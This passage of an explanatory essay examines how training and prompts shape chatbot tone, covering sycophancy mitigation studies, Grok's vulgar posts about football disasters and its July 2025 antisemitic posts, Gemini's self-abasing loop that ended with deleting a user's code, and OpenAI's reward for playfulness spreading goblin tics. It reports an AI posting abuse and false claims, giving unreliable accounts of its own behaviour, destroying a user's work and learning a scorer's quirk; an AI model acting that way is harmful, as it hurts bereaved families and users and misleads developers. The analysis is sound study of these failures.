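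Removing suspicious examples worked less well. Blank and colleagues deleted 60,000 examples flagged by a method that had identified the causes of another unwanted behaviour, but this did not reduce OLMo's sycophancy. Using less data did help. When trained on 10,000 random pairs from the Qwen3 32B and 0.6B data, the model gave in to vague objections 14.3% of the time, compared with 31.1% for 75,000 pairs. However, training on fewer pairs also teaches the model less of what the developer wants.

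Reversing the preferred and rejected replies nearly eliminated the response to vague objections, but MMLU accuracy fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because many answers no longer contained a readable choice. Taking replies from a pool of 23 models was a better compromise, causing about a third of the increase seen with the Qwen3 32B and 0.6B pair while accuracy stayed about the same. Blank and colleagues also recommend choosing two models with similar levels of sycophancy. Their results make this doubtful, since using Qwen3 14B and 4B, which have similar levels, still made OLMo much more sycophantic.

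A developer can train a model to adapt its tone to the task instead of using one tone for everything. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* found that this approach was better suited to improving honesty and reducing sycophancy, while training for constant warmth improved empathy more reliably. Neither approach was better on every task. For a comedy model, the equivalent would be to train on both harsh jokes and plain medical answers, so that the model learns when to be harsh.

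Changing a system prompt takes less work than retraining a model, but it can overcorrect. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with and without an instruction to put accuracy first. The instruction made the models less sycophantic, but seven of the eight also failed more often to support users who deserved it. Such failures were rare without the instruction. In a smaller test of four of the models, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased these failures in two.

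Naming the tone in the training prompts might stop it from spreading. Users in megasilverfist's training data only asked for information about a topic, so the swearing had no explanation except the assistant's character. If every prompt had included "swear as much as you like", the model might have learned to swear on request and otherwise stay polite, just as models trained on insecure code that users had requested did not become malicious. The experiment did not test this. Such prompts would suit a developer who wants harsh jokes on demand, but not one who wants an assistant that is always sarcastic, because the tone might disappear along with the instruction. The side effects might also remain when a user asks for the tone, since megasilverfist found that released models behaved worse when told to swear, even without any fine-tuning.

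## Public chatbots: requested insults, unrequested self-abasement and a personality that spread

In early March 2026, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, for "vulgar" comments about religions and rival football clubs. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies in public when someone mentions its account in a post. Some of the replies mocked people who had died in football disasters. Some went beyond the rude tone users had asked for and repeated a false account of one disaster that the victims' families had spent decades fighting.

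Cases like this come from real users with their own reasons for asking, so they can reveal failures that no experimenter thought to test. They are much less useful for estimating how often a failure happens. Usually only the developer has the data to estimate this or to find the cause.

### Vulgar replies about football disasters

*Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026) reports on a Sky News analysis of Grok's public replies. Some contained racist abuse of Islam and Hinduism. Others insulted the city of Liverpool and blamed the club's fans for the 1989 crush at Hillsborough stadium, which led to the deaths of 97 of them. The police had originally blamed the fans too, but new inquests found in April 2016 that the victims were unlawfully killed.

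Manchester United complained to X about vulgar comments on the 1958 Munich air disaster, which killed 23 people, including eight of the club's players. According to Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*, the two clubs' complaints also covered posts about Diogo Jota, a Liverpool forward who had died the previous summer.

Grok could have met the request for vulgarity with a crude joke about Liverpool's defending, without misstating the cause of the Hillsborough crush. It may have repeated the false story because abuse of Liverpool fans often includes it. Sports Illustrated's *‘Sickening, Irresponsible’—Man Utd, Liverpool Defeat Elon Musk in AI Battle* links the posts to "tragedy chanting", in which fans mock disasters that have struck a rival club. If a model has learned from text in which the insults and the false story appear together, a request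 for the insults may produce the story too. Ibrahim and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for their warm models' mistakes, but xAI has not confirmed it for Grok.

It is also unclear how often users, rather than Grok, brought up the disasters. Sports Illustrated describes anonymous users who set out to offend fans by mentioning the tragedies, and quotes the request to "really try to offend". An account with Celtic branding asked Grok to be vulgar about Rangers, Celtic's Glasgow rivals, and added "don't hold back". Grok blamed Rangers for the 1971 disaster at Ibrox, the club's own stadium. Harris does not say that the request mentioned Ibrox, so Grok may have introduced the subject.

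A developer would need different safeguards for the two cases. A filter that looks for the names of disasters in users' requests would block a request for a joke about Munich. If a user asks for abuse in general and the model replies with a joke about Munich, only a check on the reply could catch it.

Harris notes that some requests for vulgar comments got no reply, perhaps because xAI had blocked certain terms. Nobody has published a count of the requests, refusals and harmless answers. Offensive replies also attract more attention than dull ones, so the examples in the press are a poor sample of what Grok wrote that weekend. The examples do show that ordinary users could get offensive replies from a widely available product, and that those replies could reach the public before anyone checked them.

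### What the clubs, the government and X did

The clubs' complaints had some effect. Sports Illustrated reported that X removed the posts on the same Sunday, 8 March, but the next day Inside World Football's *Grok’s offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned* reported that some were still visible. Sports Illustrated may have been referring only to the posts the clubs had complained about.

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called the posts "sickening and irresponsible". It added that the Online Safety Act covers chatbots that let users share content, and that these services must prevent illegal content, including hatred and abuse. Companies that break the act can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue.

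Grok's account defended the posts. When users objected to the abuse of Liverpool fans, it replied that the abuse "doesn't qualify as hate speech under UK law" because the law does not protect fans of a football club. It later acknowledged that prosecutors had been bringing cases against people for tragedy chanting, but called its own words an exaggerated response to a request for "vulgar football banter". In another reply, it wrote, "I follow prompts to deliver without added censorship."

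These replies are weak evidence about why Grok wrote the original posts. A language model can produce a plausible account of its own behaviour without any information about its training, its filters or the instructions that affected it. The line about censorship could be accurate, or it could be the sort of thing a character like Grok would say. Journalists quoted it partly because X and xAI were saying so little. Reuters reported on 8 March that X was investigating and that neither company had immediately responded to its questions.

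X gave a brief answer the next day, when one of its executives, Wifredo Fernández, appeared before a parliamentary committee. According to the transcript in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Disinformation diplomacy* (2026), he said that there had been "some unacceptable generated responses" and that X had acted on the posts under its policies. He added that engineers were investigating to prevent a repeat, but did not say what had gone wrong.

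His letter to another committee on 24 April, *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing* (Fernández, 2026), sets out the rules that apply to Grok. Posts from Grok's account must follow the same rules as a human user's posts, including those on hateful conduct and harassment. xAI also trains its models to decline harmful requests, gives them high-priority instructions about what to refuse, and filters some requests and replies. The letter was mainly about violence against women and girls, misinformation and access for researchers, and contains no findings about the football posts.

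The UK regulator, Ofcom, knew about the posts, but it was already investigating X over something else. It had opened a formal investigation on 12 January, after people used Grok to create and share sexual deepfakes of real people, including children (Ofcom, 2026). On 20 April, a government minister told Parliament that the investigation was still active and that the government was seeking to close gaps in the law (Narayan, 2026, *Grok*). In October, X sent Ofcom its first quarterly report on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content (Ofcom, 2026). Such reports may show how quickly X removes abusive posts, but they are unlikely to explain why a chatbot wrote them.

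### The instructions that xAI blamed in July 2025

Grok had caused a worse scandal eight months earlier, in July 2025, when it posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler, sometimes without prompting from users. That time, xAI published an explanation. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the posts followed an update to code that Grok depended on, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. xAI noticed the posts the next morning and paused Grok's replies that evening.

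The company then ran ablations, tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see which part causes a problem. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, reproduced the resulting statement, in which xAI blamed three passages in Grok's instructions. In the first, it described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". In the second, it asked Grok to "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in the response. In the third, it asked Grok to reply like a human, "keep it engaging" and avoid repeating information from the original post.

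Only the first of these passages mentions offending anyone, and the other two could appear in the instructions for almost any chatty assistant. But if users in a thread are trading slurs, a reply that matches their tone will contain slurs too. xAI concluded that the instruction to follow the thread's tone had made Grok prioritize consistency with earlier posts over responding responsibly or refusing. It also found that Grok sometimes ignored its core values to be engaging.

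An instruction to match the user's tone therefore lets whoever posts first set the level of hostility. The same instruction could produce gentle teasing in a conversation about baking and racist abuse in one among racists. If Grok's reply becomes part of the thread, it can also influence the tone of later replies, much as stored comments could in the simulated comedy club.

Many people suspected an instruction that was not among the three xAI blamed. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that xAI had updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The offensive posts came soon afterwards. This instruction closely resembles the one about offending people who are politically correct.

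The timing makes it reasonable to suspect the public instruction. xAI's tests are in principle better evidence, because they compared Grok's behaviour under different instructions, but the company's statement gives no figures. Readers cannot tell how often Grok wrote hateful replies with each passage included, or whether the passages did more damage together than separately. An outside researcher would need the model, the old code and the original threads to repeat the tests.

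xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing code. That may have dealt with the passages it blamed, but it could not stop users from asking for abuse directly. On 9 July, Musk had said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". His description fits the football posts of March 2026 better than the Nazi references that nobody had requested. The same fault may have been present both times, but X and xAI have not published tests of the March replies, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

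### Who may ask for an insult

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company's models should behave and gives each rule or instruction a level of authority. When two conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, gives two examples. A request for help with making a bomb can't override a hard safety limit. A user who asks to be roasted, however, should generally get the roast, because the rule against abuse has lower authority than the user's request.

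In that example, the person who asks for the insult is also its target. Someone who writes "roast my haircut" has agreed to hear rude remarks about the haircut and can stop the conversation at any point. The families of the people who died at Hillsborough had not agreed to any such remarks, and they could come across the posts without ever using Grok.

The example therefore does not show how a model should respond when users want to insult someone else. A blanket refusal would rule out a lot of ordinary comedy, including jokes about politicians and friendly abuse between rival fans. The right response depends on whether the target is a public figure or a private person, whether the joke relies on a false accusation, and whether it mocks a missed penalty or a death. A single hostility setting would not capture these differences.

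OpenAI also updated its *Model Spec* in August to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). If a user asked for a joke about Liverpool fans causing the disaster, a model applying that guidance could correct the premise and still offer to be rude about the team.

Published rules describe intended behaviour, which can differ from what a model does. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that the company's production models did not yet fully reflect it. To find out whether ChatGPT follows the rule on roasts, researchers would have to request insults with and without the target's consent and rate the replies.

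Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes a similar approach to consent. Under the January 2026 version, users may ask for crude language and for blunt or harsh feedback. But if a business that builds a product on Claude instructs it to demean users in ways they would not want, Claude should ignore the instruction. As with OpenAI's example, these rules protect users more clearly than they protect the people being discussed.

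Fernández's letter describes xAI's policy in broader terms. Its models should decline requests that show an intent to cause serious harm. A fan who asks for vulgar jokes about a rival club may not seem to intend serious harm, so a model could comply without breaking this policy. The post Grok publishes might still break X's rules on harassment or hateful conduct, and X would then have to remove it. The letter also mentions filters on replies, but only for certain categories of risk, and it does not specify whether these include mockery of the dead.

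### Gemini's self-loathing replies

In the summer of 2025, Google's Gemini disparaged itself without being asked. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* describes a screenshot from June in which Gemini wrote "I am a fool" and said it had made too many mistakes to be trusted. It then deleted the code files it had created. TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* quotes a reply that begins "I quit" and recommends that the user "find a more competent assistant". The two articles' quotations share a long sentence word for word, so they probably come from the same reply.

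A second example came from a Reddit user who had asked Gemini to fix a bug in some code. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic* reports that Gemini failed repeatedly and said it was going to have a "complete and total mental breakdown". It then called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet and several kinds of universe, including impossible ones, before writing "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

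Many readers found this funny, because the list grows more and more absurd, as a stand-up comedian's might, and a chatbot has no family to disgrace. But they were laughing at Gemini's failure. Nothing in the reply suggests that it was meant as a joke for the user, who had come for working code.

Gemini could have made a self-deprecating joke, such as "I have now fixed this bug four times, which tells you something about the first three." This would have admitted a fault that the user had already seen, and Gemini could then have made a fifth attempt. Its actual reply turned one programming failure into a judgement on its own worth, and continued until it was useless. The reply was extremely self-exposing, but any humour was accidental. Gemini sounded more like the remorseful assistant in *Open Character Training* than a comedian, although Maiya and colleagues had trained that assistant to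 belittle itself.

Logan Kilpatrick, who led product for Google's AI Studio, responded on 7 August. He called the problem an "annoying infinite looping bug", said Google was working on a fix, and added that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day". TechRadar noted that Google gave no more detail about the cause.

A loop can explain why Gemini repeated itself. After several sentences that begin "I am a disgrace to", another one becomes very likely, and each repetition strengthens the pattern. But the loop does not explain why the repeated sentences were self-insults, since Gemini could have got stuck on "Let me try again" or on a line of code instead.

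The self-abasement has several possible causes, and the screenshots aren't enough to tell them apart. Programmers write exasperated comments about their own mistakes, and a model that learns from such text may continue a series of failures in the same voice. Training an assistant to apologise could also have made it likely to blame itself. Harmless-looking training data could be another cause, since Ye and colleagues showed that it can make a small model act distressed when users criticise its work.

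Google DeepMind said that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic, according to *Google Gemini struggles to write code*. This is only an upper limit. For a service that writes 100 million replies a day, it would fit any number of faulty replies under a million. The figure also refers to the looping bug, so it may include loops without any self-criticism and leave out shorter replies in which Gemini called itself a fool only once.

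Even a rare failure of this kind can do a lot of harm if the model is working as an agent. Besides wasting the user's time with insults to itself, the model might call itself untrustworthy and delete the project. A test for self-abasement in coding assistants should therefore record what the model does next as well as how harshly it describes itself.

### ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality

Several products let users choose a tone from a menu. In February 2025, xAI gave Grok an "unhinged" voice mode that swore at and insulted users. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's preset personalities included Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Nerdy and Cynical. A month later, OpenAI added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm. None of these settings was named for self-deprecation, and a preset such as Cynical combines sarcasm, attitude and choice of target in one option.

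The Nerdy personality affected users who had never chosen it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. With full access to its own training data, OpenAI could look for a cause, which journalists could not do with Grok or Gemini.

OpenAI first noticed the habit after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked the company to include it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI was not very worried at this stage. A word that was rare to begin with may still be rare after a 175% rise, which makes it 2.75 times as frequent.

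Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated among users of the Nerdy personality. Its system prompt described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" that should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". It did not mention goblins. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

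| | Nerdy | All other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ChatGPT responses | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| Share of "goblin" mentions | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Mentions per response, relative to the ChatGPT average | 26.7 | 0.34 |

The last row divides the share of mentions by the share of responses. Dividing 26.7 by 0.34 gives about 78, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response elsewhere. The proportion of responses mentioning goblins need not differ by the same factor, because a single response could mention them repeatedly.

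A third of the mentions of goblins still came from outside the Nerdy personality. Some of these were presumably legitimate, since people ask ChatGPT about fantasy games and folk tales. Replacing every Nerdy response with an ordinary one would have reduced the mentions by about 66%.

The ratio of 78 also does not measure the effect of the prompt alone. Someone who picks a personality called Nerdy may be more likely to ask about role-playing games. OpenAI reduced this problem by comparing different answers to the same task in training data.

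### How a reward for playfulness favoured goblins

OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach its models to follow the Nerdy prompt, rewarding answers that suited the personality. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same tasks, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and others containing neither word. The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with either word in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked.

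The 76.2% is a share of datasets, not of individual answers with goblins, and OpenAI did not publish how much higher those answers scored. Even a small advantage could matter, because reinforcement learning applies the reward repeatedly.

The reward for mentioning creatures was unintended. Creatures happened to appear in answers that the scorer rated as playful, and the model learned the part that was easy to repeat. A developer who rewarded sarcasm could have the same problem with a stock insult. If the scorer tended to give higher scores to answers that called the user "genius", the model might learn to use the word everywhere, including in replies to people who had just failed an exam.

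OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. To find out whether the habit of mentioning creatures had spread beyond that prompt, the company tracked creature words during training both with and without it. As mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

Both of OpenAI's findings can be true because the same proportional growth can add very different numbers of goblins. Suppose that at some point in training, 10,000 answers with the Nerdy prompt contained 78 goblins and 10,000 answers without it contained one. If both rates doubled, the same number of answers would contain 156 goblins with the prompt and two without it. Goblins would still be heavily concentrated in the Nerdy personality, even though the habit was growing just as fast proportionally elsewhere.

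The parallel growth is good evidence that training for one personality affected the others, as one would expect from controlled experiments on fine-tuning. It is not quite proof, because other parts of the training could have favoured creatures at the same time. OpenAI could have tested this directly by training two copies of the model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, but its account describes no such comparison.

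OpenAI also found that the habit could build up from one model to the next, because developers often reuse answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning or as preference data. If the rewarded answers mention goblins more often, so will the examples, and a model trained on them will mention goblins more readily. The examples need not include the prompt that originally asked for playfulness. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

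The evidence concerns particular words more than the personality as a whole. OpenAI did not report whether ordinary responses also became more playful, more irreverent or more likely to undercut pretension. These changes would be harder to measure, because a program can count mentions of goblins but has to interpret a sentence to detect irreverence. Similarly, if a sarcastic personality spread to other settings, an unusual insult would be easy to find, but a slight increase in contempt for the user could pass unnoticed.

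### Removing the goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after the launch of GPT-5.4, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures from later training and filtered out examples containing creature words. The frogs show one difficulty with such a filter. Removing every mention of an animal may discard useful examples about biology, but a filter limited to known tics may miss new ones.

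These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. ChatGPT never offered a Nerdy personality with this model, yet GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without the personality. Removing a personality stops users from choosing it but does not undo what a model has already learned or clean the data used to train its successor.

OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins immediately when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. The company added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress them, and later published a command that lets users run Codex without that instruction. The goblins then return because the instruction only discouraged the habit and didn't change the model's weights.
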